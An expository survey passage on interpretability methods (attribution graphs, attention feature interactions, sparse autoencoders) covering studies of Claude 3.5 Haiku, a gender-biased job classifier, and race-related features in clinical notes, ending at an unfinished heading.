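One prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally, then ends partway through a second sentence, after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, Ameisen and colleagues found direct edges from the features on the earlier "Sally" to the output. These edges show that Haiku said "Sally" because the word is in the text, but not why it copied that word instead of another. Researchers had already explained this in much smaller models, where an attention head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" the last time. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is in some ways a step backward here.

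The gap matters more when choosing what to copy is the whole decision. When asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answered "B". In the graph, this answer comes from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph doesn't show why 1945 is the right year. From the graph alone, a reader couldn't tell whether Haiku had assessed the dates or simply tends to pick the middle option.

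Both failures come from freezing the attention patterns. An attention head gives every earlier token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and brings in information from each token according to its weight. The graph takes the weights as given. To explain them, a researcher has to explain the scores, which in the simplest design have this form:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q is the activation at the current token, x_k is the activation at an earlier token, and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. If each activation is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token:

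score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms with constants and reconstruction errors

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applied this expansion to GPT-2 small. In a sentence that mentions "WebM" twice, it found that the second "Web" attends to the first "M" mainly through a "Web" feature paired with a "previous token was Web" feature. The drawback is the number of pairs, which reaches 10,000 for every head when each token has 100 active features.

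Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the idea to Haiku and also recorded which attention heads carried each edge of the graph. The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they replaced transcoders with SAEs trained on the activations at every layer, which let each edge cross only one layer. As a result, the arithmetic for the MLP steps is no longer exact, and the edges may hold only for the prompt being studied.

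On the Aunt Sally prompt, the method supplied the missing part. One set of heads connects the first name "Sally" to the title before it and marks it as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the input these heads receive from "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names. This required editing roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many edits were needed when the researchers held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, so other heads probably act as backups, like the receipt feature in the kettle example.

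For the World War II question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. They tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. This is progress because it connects "B" to a representation of 1945 as correct, but it doesn't explain why 1945 counted as correct. The graph traces the "correct answer" features back to a feature for 1945 as the end of the war and to features on the relevant words of the question, and error nodes hide the inputs beyond those.

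Asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes". Kamath and colleagues found that some heads respond when the object and the stated colour fit together, and others respond when they clash. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No". The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Anyone working from a list of active features such as "banana", "yellow" and "correct answer" would probably have concluded that Haiku recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, but the study found no clear evidence of this.

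An explanation that fits one prompt may still describe an attention head poorly. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) returned to the head that selects the multiple-choice answer and examined it on general text. None of the examples that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, including in dialogues and sentiment tasks, but they couldn't describe its function precisely enough to test the description.

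They understood another head much better. Among other things, it links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs on individual examples suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The pairwise account seemed to fit each example but would have failed claim 6, that the account predicts what happens when the input changes.

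Other researchers change the model to make its attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further to remove most of its attention links. In one of its examples, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the original model, and computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. But the graph explains the retrained model, and it explains the original only if both reach the answer in the same way.

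There are also tools for existing models. Neuronpedia now offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with features for both attention and MLPs, based on work by the research group OpenMOSS. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into readable components in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, on two tasks where attention was already known to be central. Luger and colleagues still consider the general problem open. They argue that existing replacements for attention layers break a head's output into simple parts but leave its attention pattern as hard to interpret as before.

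### A refusal that starts in error nodes

One failure of the method that Ameisen and colleagues describe involves a request for harmful software, written with scrambled spelling and erratic capitals, which Haiku refuses. The graph contains refusal-related features just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. They don't find this surprising, since the dictionary was trained on ordinary text and probably approximates the model poorly on text this odd, but odd inputs are often the ones people most want explained.

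Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that a reader can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error node. If features supplied 90% of the input at each of five successive steps, completeness would be about 0.9, but the replacement score would be only about 0.59 (0.9⁵).

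For one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, the graph from a 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was nearly the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. The joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others reports that many graphs of open models have too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

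Improvements since then have been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers within a fixed total. On 100 prompts, it scored best of the four designs compared, beating a version with a fixed number per layer by 0.04 on the replacement score and by 0.008 on completeness. A higher replacement score can come from using more features. The design in second place on that score had the worst reconstruction of the four, but it used 452 features per token instead of 360, which gave influence more routes through the graph.

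Making the replacement model behave more like the original doesn't necessarily help either. The joint review describes fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The gap shrank from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Another option is to trace the model's own neurons. A graph that includes all of them has a replacement score of 1 because it involves no approximation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing as SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested 30 prompts and found that, with 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons and another did not. Ameisen and colleagues had found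 neurons clearly worse on all their measures. Even if neurons perform as well as transcoders, a reader still has to interpret them, and many are polysemantic.

### When the cause is a silent feature

Haiku replies that it can't find a record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays. Lindsey and colleagues traced this answer to a group of "can't answer" features. These appear to be active by default when the prompt is in chat format, and "unfamiliar name" features strengthen them.

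Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive. Haiku answers partly because of this suppression, but a standard attribution graph shows only active features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the chat format and −4 from "known person". The total is −1, so the feature is inactive and the graph omits it, along with the edge that would show "known person" suppressing it.

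The same mechanism seems to explain a real mistake. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name a paper. On the Karpathy prompt, several "known person" and "known answer" features were weakly active and suppressed the "can't answer" features. On the Batson prompt, none of the "known answer" features was active. Karpathy's familiar name was apparently enough to switch off Haiku's default reply, even though Haiku did not have the right answer.

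The interventions mostly support this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them on the Karpathy prompt eventually produced a refusal. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku refuse, although the account suggests it might. The edits also had to be very strong compared with the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

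The researchers found the inactive features by comparing prompts. A feature that is active for Batkin but inactive for Jordan may be one that Jordan's name suppresses. This works well if the researcher already suspects which difference matters, in this case whether the name is familiar. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, as future work, ablating active features one at a time and noting which inactive ones become active.

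### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that was active on all of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found none. Each candidate was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became narrower as the dictionary grew. Labels such as "say Austin" can therefore mislead, because they suggest that a dictionary contains one feature for each word the model might produce.

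This is feature splitting, in which the dictionary has many specialised features for what a person would treat as one concept. Each feature may be interpretable, for example as a different context in which "during" is likely. But splitting can distort an explanation that ranks features by attribution. If a concept adds 2.0 to the score through ten features that contribute 0.2 each, all ten rank below an unrelated feature that contributes 0.5, and a reader who looks only at the top of the list will miss the most important concept.

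Feature absorption is a related problem. A specialised feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover, and the general feature no longer activates on them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Another example, from the first section, is the feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short". In an explanation of one decision, absorption can make a concept seem absent when the model has represented it through a different feature.

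The usual remedy is to group related features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this probably loses information and makes prompts hard to compare, because different prompts may activate different subsets of the group. Smaller dictionaries have broader features but capture less of the computation.

Another approach is to build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs contain small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each must reconstruct the activation on its own, so the smallest has to learn general features while the larger ones can add detail. Ameisen and colleagues think such designs may help, but the designs don't show which level matters for a given answer, because a model may use a broad concept in one context and a narrow one in another.

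Even when the features are the right ones, their labels are often too coarse. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made numerous mistakes when they labelled addition features from examples of text. For instance, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They caught these errors only because addition is unusually easy to test. Researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse for the dozens of similar features related to refusals.

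### Hours of reading for one word

An attribution graph explains one output token. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that the graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma 2 2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features and takes an experienced researcher about two hours to read. Longer prompts make larger graphs because each added token has its own active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph to save memory.

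Pruning makes a graph easier to read but leaves more unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt about an acronym to four different sizes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A 27-node diagram might fit on a page, but more than 40% of the weighted input to its nodes comes from errors or pruned features.

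Language models can now do much of the reading. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five examples of text and then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with 585 features. The system found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Its groups did about as well as those made by people, or better, in automated tests of how well a group's description identifies the group's members.

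The system did less well when nobody knew in advance what to look for. Patel and colleagues ran it on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another language model select the ten most interesting graphs, and found two of those worth presenting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many features for rivers were active although the text never mentions water. They were looking for surprises and read only ten graphs themselves, so two in 1,000 is not a success rate. Still, making graphs easier to annotate hasn't produced many clear explanations for ordinary text. On arithmetic, the system's labels were too coarse to recover the structure that other work has established.

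Birardi and Paulo group features by their responses to a handful of related prompts, and they test the groups by intervention. To redirect an answer, they suppress the groups for one item and amplify those for another. In 49 swaps towards Texas, their automatic groups produced "Austin" 40 times, and groups that a person had made for the Dallas prompt did so 38 times. Random features never did. The success rate varied widely across similar two-step questions:

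| Question | Swaps that worked |
|---|---|
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 77.8% |
| Capital of the state that contains a city | 72.8% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% |
| First name of the artist who painted a picture | 18.9% |

These rates are generous because, for each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a suitable strength when the default failed, and counted the best result. The method did much worse on painters than on authors, which suggests that its success on capitals is weak evidence that it will work on other questions, even ones with the same structure.

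Many decisions also don't correspond to any single token. Lindsey and colleagues could study refusals by tracing the word "I" because Haiku's refusals begin with "I apologize". *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead uses graphs that trace the score of a linear probe, so a researcher can find which features made a concept detectable on a given prompt, whatever word came next. Such a graph explains why the probe could detect the concept, but not necessarily why the model made its decision.

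Longer outputs make the method harder to use. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it gives a verdict, a graph for the verdict might show little more than the model copying its conclusion from the previous line, as in the World War II example. To find out where the conclusion came from, someone would have to trace the earlier tokens as well. At two hours each, reading 2,000 graphs would take 4,000 hours. At 5 cents each, automatic annotation would cost $100, but that price is for short prompts and heavily pruned graphs, and someone would still have to combine the results into one account. An AI agent that takes hundreds of actions adds tool results and earlier decisions to the text that each graph must cover. Attention over such distances is also less well understood. Luger and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on heads that often attend far back in a text,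 and they suggest long transcripts as a subject for future work.

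## A job classifier that relied on gender

A classifier is easier to study than a model that writes text because it has only a few possible answers and researchers can average a feature's effect over many inputs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They looked for the features that influenced the answers, removed those that seemed unrelated to the job, and checked whether the classifiers still relied on gender. They first released the work in March 2024, and other researchers have since repeated, adapted and criticised the experiment.

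### Two ways to get the right answer

The data come from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues took two sets from it. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can label it perfectly using either profession or gender. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so it shows whether the classifier learned profession or gender.

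Each classifier consists of a language model, either Pythia-70M or Gemma 2 2B, and a linear probe. The language model processes the biography, and the probe predicts a label from the model's activations at one layer, averaged over all tokens. Only the probe was trained on the biographies, using just the ambiguous set.

On the balanced set, the Pythia classifier predicted the right profession 61.9% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. These figures imply that it classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses correctly, but only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses.

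### Estimating what each feature contributed

To find the features responsible, Marks and colleagues estimated each one's indirect effect. For single inputs, this is the change in the output after ablation:

indirect effect = m(x | a = 0) − m(x)

Here x is the biography, a is the feature's activation, and m is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Suppose the correct label is "nurse" and removing a feature lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.6. Then m rises from 0.11 to 0.51, and the indirect effect is about 0.4. A positive value means the feature helped the classifier reach the correct answer.

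To avoid a separate run for every feature, they used an estimate:

estimated effect = −a × (average of ∂m/∂a)

The average covers ten values of the feature between zero and its actual activation. Using only the gradient at the actual activation would give the attribution formula from the first section with the sign reversed. Marks and colleagues found that the single gradient works well for most features but underestimates effects in the earliest layers.

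The researchers added up each feature's estimated effects over the tokens of a biography, averaged the totals over many biographies, and kept the features whose average exceeded a threshold. This left 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. The selected features therefore describe how the classifier generally behaves. A feature that determined the classification of one unusual biography but rarely mattered elsewhere could easily fall below the threshold.

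### Removing features that had nothing to do with the job

The researchers then examined each selected feature by looking at the texts that activated it most and the words it promoted. One Pythia feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", so they removed it. They kept another that was active on "nurse" and "RN". They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features irrelevant to the job, and set them to zero.

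The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, in per cent. "Worst" is the accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst.

| Classifier | Pythia: all | Pythia: worst | Gemma: all | Gemma: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| Features removed by hand | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Same, with the probe retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
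| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 5.6 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

Removing the features by hand nearly ended the classifier's reliance on gender. Its answers then matched gender 54.0% of the time for Pythia and 51.5% for Gemma, where chance is 50%. In Gemma, the removal also lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from almost 100% to about 78%. Retraining the probe on the same ambiguous data restored this accuracy without bringing the bias back.

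This is good evidence for claim 3, that the features changed the output, in many individual decisions. In Pythia, accuracy on female professors and male nurses rose from about 25% to about 85%, so the ablation must have changed the answer for at least 60% of them. For a female nurse, the answer nearly always stayed "nurse". The same gender features may have been just as active on her biography, but the rest of the text was enough for the classifier to answer "nurse" without them. "Because she is a woman" therefore explains the mistake about a female professor much better than the correct answer about a female nurse.

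The random control is weaker than it looks because most features are inactive on any given text, so removing 55 at random changes very little. Under claim 3, the random features should be of similar size. The comparison with neurons is also slightly uneven, because Marks and colleagues set features to zero but set neurons to their average values.

### Circuits small enough to read

Ablation shows that the removed features mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the computation the selected features cover. For that, Marks and colleagues defined two scores, which they tested on another task, choosing between verb forms such as "has" and "have". A circuit C is a set of features and error terms. They hold everything outside it at its average value and measure the model's preference for the correct verb:

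faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the whole model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything held at its average. If the preference is 4.0 in the whole model, 0 with the empty circuit and 3.0 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. For completeness, they calculate the same score for everything outside the circuit. A result near 0 is best, because it means that the rest of the model can't do the task alone. (The completeness score for attribution graphs in the previous section is a different measure.)

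Averaged over four types of sentence, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Explaining even half of the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. These scores leave out the first third of each circuit, where features tend to respond to particular words that differ between the training and test sentences. The scores also depend on the error terms, and removing the errors for the main activations between layers severely disrupted the model.

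Shi and colleagues correctly observe that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller than the ones with high faithfulness scores, and scored only 0.21 each. These two circuits, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Marks and colleagues had set the threshold to get a circuit that was small enough to annotate and scored above 0.2. The interpreted circuits therefore cover about a fifth of the behaviour. Neither the 0.21 nor the higher scores apply to the biography classifier, for which the main evidence is the change in accuracy.

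### A shortcut that the experimenters had planted

This shortcut was much easier to find than one that nobody suspects. The experimenters had chosen data in which gender perfectly predicted the label, and they read the features knowing both the task and the likely shortcut. For Gemma, they also used the balanced set to pick the layer where the original probe did worst, which left the most room for improvement.

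Marks and colleagues can reply that nearly all earlier methods for removing a shortcut need labelled examples in which it fails, such as biographies of male nurses, whereas they chose the features without any. The person inspecting the features also doesn't have to guess the shortcut in advance, only judge whether each feature is relevant to the job. Judging by hand worked about as well as choosing the features with balanced labels, with higher worst-group accuracy for Pythia and slightly lower for Gemma.

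The keyword classifier shares this advantage. Its only input is how similar a biography's activation is to those of 20 hand-picked words such as "hospital" and "tenure". It beat the ablation on Gemma until Marks and colleagues retrained the probe. The advantage also depends on relevance being obvious. "Née" is clearly irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, but relevance is harder to judge for race in clinical notes, where researchers have since tried the same kind of ablation.

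A more damaging criticism is that the task didn't need sparse features. The LessWrong post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* repeated the Pythia experiment (SHIFT is the name of the method). With pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" deleted from the biographies, a new probe trained on an early layer reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as ablation with retraining. A probe at the layer that Marks and colleagues used reached 86.5% overall.

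They also found that much of the original effect came from ten features in the embedding, the first step of the model, where each token's activation doesn't yet depend on its context. Removing only these ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 58.5% for removing only the other 45 and 76% for removing all 55.

The explanation can still be correct, since features for "she" and "her" are the right ones to name if the classifier relied on those words. But deleting the words from the input and watching the answer would have shown the same thing with less effort. One commenter replied that the features can expose a shortcut that nobody has noticed, while word deletion requires knowing which words to delete. The commenter also worried that the method may have worked only because it amounted to word deletion, in which case it might fail wherever word deletion fails. They thought that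 only tests on other tasks could settle this.

### From experiment to benchmark

Later versions mostly used the experiment to compare SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human reader with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and added a second dataset, of Amazon reviews. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

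score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, the original ablation would score 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma. Agreement between the automated judge and human labels was only moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores with and without the judge were closely correlated (0.81), so Karvonen and colleagues also offered a version that saves compute by using a probe trained to detect gender, instead of the judge, to pick the features.

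*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, adopted the version that takes less work, which changes what the experiment measures. The original tested whether a person could recognise the shortcut by reading features, without labels that separate gender from profession. The benchmark starts from gender labels and tests whether a few features can be used to remove gender information while leaving profession information intact. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also relied on labels, choosing its features with balanced ones. With SAEs specialised for a narrow domain, it raised Pythia's worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining.

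The benchmark score was also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that when the test removed 500 features, the score fell as SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With 10 features, it still fell for two of the four SAEs. On artificial data with known true features, worse SAEs scored higher when the test removed large numbers of features. Chanin recommends dropping the test, but *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still used it in August 2026. The audit concerns the ranking of SAEs, so it doesn't undermine the accuracy changes in the original experiment.

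### Features built with knowledge of the task

A different way to judge SAE features is to compare them with features that researchers build for the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had established that the model uses the two names and their order. To build a feature for "the recipient is Mary", they took the average activation over sentences with that recipient and subtracted the average over all sentences:

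u(Mary) = average activation when the recipient is Mary − average activation overall

Adding u(John) − u(Mary) to an activation should make the model behave as if the recipient were John. An edit counted as accurate if the model predicted the same next word as it did when the activation was copied in from a sentence whose recipient was John.

The researchers allowed an equally small edit with the SAEs, removing one feature and adding another. Standard SAEs did much worse than the purpose-built features. TopK SAEs and, to a lesser extent, another newer design were competitive, especially when the researchers chose whichever features best produced the edit. Choosing features by how well they matched a label such as "the recipient is Mary" worked less well. This matters for explanation because someone explaining a decision has to rely on the labels.

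The good results also came from SAEs trained on sentences of this one type. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did worse at editing, and their reconstructions preserved less of the model's ability to do the task. A general-purpose SAE is likely to be the only kind available for a decision that nobody anticipated. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences follow rigid templates and that they chose the concepts themselves.

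### When one concept is removed

The biography experiment removed dozens of features at once, but an explanation of a single decision usually names only a few. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often removing just one concept changes the label. The study used seven models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging film reviews, and detecting offence and sentiment in tweets. It compared 20 concepts from a plain SAE with 20 from ClassifSAE, the paper's own variant, and 20 from each of three other methods.

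The table gives the range over the seven models, averaged over the tasks. The label-change figures include only sentences where the removed concept was active. Coherence measures how similar in meaning those sentences are, using a separate language model.

| Method | Labels changed | Coherence | Sentences on which a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 2–16% | 0.06–0.31 | 18–45% |
| ClassifSAE | 10–18% | 0.35–0.47 | 8–10% |
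| HI-Concept | 7–34% | 0.06–0.20 | 39–62% |
| ConceptSHAP | 1–7% | 0.19–0.39 | 23–38% |
| Independent component analysis | 2–4% | 0.01–0.06 | 100% |

HI-Concept, which trains its concepts to have large effects, changed the most labels on most of the models. But its concepts were active on about half of all sentences, and those sentences had little in common. ClassifSAE's concepts were easier to interpret but usually had smaller effects. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reconcile large effects with interpretability.

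Even with ClassifSAE, removing an active concept left the label unchanged more than 80% of the time. This is probably because several concepts usually support the same label, as with the female nurse, and the remaining ones are enough to keep it. The concepts did capture most of the relevant information, since replacing the activation with ClassifSAE's reconstruction preserved at least 95% of the model's decisions.

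ClassifSAE's concepts may also reveal less about the causes of a decision than their names suggest. ClassifSAE learns them partly by predicting the model's own answer, and for most of the models it uses the second-to-last layer, where the label may already be largely determined. A concept such as "cybersecurity" could therefore be part of the reason the model classified a news story as technology, or it could be a more detailed description of a label that earlier layers had already determined.

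## Medical decisions: a textbook patient and real hospital notes

A diagnosis usually depends on several findings, none of which would settle it alone. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku diagnosed an invented case of this kind and found a readable path from the symptoms to the answer. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, worked mostly with notes about real patients and looked for signs that Gemma 2 relies on race. Strengthening one feature they found had a large effect, but removing it and similar features changed almost nothing on realistic tasks.

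### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Haiku has to complete a sentence naming the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its two most likely answers are visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). The prompt doesn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, but both answers are signs of it.

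In the attribution graph, features for the pregnancy and each symptom activate a group of preeclampsia features. Some of these are most active on the word "preeclampsia", others on its symptoms or on any discussion of the condition. The group then activates features for further signs of preeclampsia, including the two likely answers. The graph also contains features for a weaker candidate diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts such as cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder).

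The graph also shows how much each finding contributed. Pregnancy is by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings add less. Haiku's written explanation also gives preeclampsia as the diagnosis, but it doesn't include the findings' relative contributions.

When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia features, the features for other preeclampsia symptoms switched off and Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is a common symptom of gallbladder disease, the runner-up diagnosis in the graph. A damaged model could have produced almost any symptom, so an answer that fits the runner-up is good evidence for claim 3, that the features changed this output.

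This evidence comes from a single inhibition experiment, so it is still weaker than the evidence in the Dallas example, where swapping in five other places produced five correct capitals. A stronger test would change the description of the patient. If pregnancy matters most, describing her as not pregnant should weaken the preeclampsia features much more than removing the headache does.

### Why ask about chest pain?

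Another of their patients is a 45-year-old man with fatigue, mild shortness of breath and ankles that swell by the evening. Haiku would ask about chest pain. Part of the graph makes sense, since the swelling and breathlessness activate features for heart failure. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also promote "chest pain", but they receive only weak input from the listed symptoms, so the graph doesn't clearly show why they were active.

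In its written explanation, Haiku gives two reasons for the question: the answer would change the diagnostic approach, and chest pain could point to something life-threatening. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether either reason influenced the choice. Haiku may have compared how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis, or it may simply associate chest pain with heart trouble, and either process would produce the same word. A doctor deciding whether to trust the suggestion would want to know which it was, because an association alone would also lead Haiku to suggest asking about chest pain when the answer wouldn't help.

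A third graph, for a woman with a sudden severe headache, contains features for meningitis, which isn't a particularly likely diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. They stress that their cases are simple, with textbook symptoms and an obvious candidate diagnosis, and that the results don't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

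### Looking for race in discharge summaries

Ahsan and Wallace looked for signs that a patient's race influenced a model's decisions when it shouldn't. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for these models. Each SAE had about 16,000 features and covered a middle layer. The text came from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, and they kept only adult patients who had reported their race as white or as Black or African American.

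For each discharge summary, the researchers recorded each feature's highest value on any token. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's race from these values, with a penalty that pushes it to rely on few features. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the classifier usually had to use other information.

In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African American ethnicity. If someone picked one Black and one white patient at random and guessed that the patient whose summary activates this feature more is Black, they would be right 63% of the time with the 2B model and 72% with the 9B model, compared with 50% by chance.

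The texts that activated the feature most strongly included the words "Black" and "African American", as expected. They also mentioned conditions that are more common among Black patients in the United States, such as preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy. But the feature was also active on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

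*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tested whether an older language model trained on MIMIC-III notes had absorbed such associations from biased records. About 66% of the model's significant associations between demographic groups and descriptive language contradicted the patterns in those notes, rising to 80% for Black patients. Checking the training data would therefore not have revealed most of them.

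### Vehicle repairs and heart valves

Many of the labels were no use for hospital text. Neuronpedia described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In general text, this feature is active on phrases about replacing computer drives, but in the discharge summaries it was active on aortic and mitral valve replacements. Another feature, labelled as about highway development, responded to words such as "bypass", which in a hospital usually refers to blood vessels.

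Ahsan and Wallace therefore had Llama 3.1 70B write new labels from hospital text. For each feature, they gave the model the ten passages that activated the feature most and ten that didn't activate it. To score a label, they tested whether it could distinguish new passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. The first feature's new label was medical procedures and replacements, often involving valves, and the second's was access to blood vessels, dialysis and blood flow.

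The old labels were not entirely wrong, since the feature may represent what replacing a valve and replacing a drive have in common. But a doctor who read "vehicle maintenance" in an explanation of a cardiac decision would dismiss the explanation or suspect a fault. Claim 1, that the label is right, therefore needs testing on the kind of text where the explanation will be used.

Relabelling also has limits. The new label for the race feature in the 2B model was the term "African-American" ethnicity, and it didn't mention cocaine or prison. Ahsan and Wallace found those associations by reading the passages, so an explanation that listed only labels would have left out their most important finding.

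### Steering towards "belligerent"

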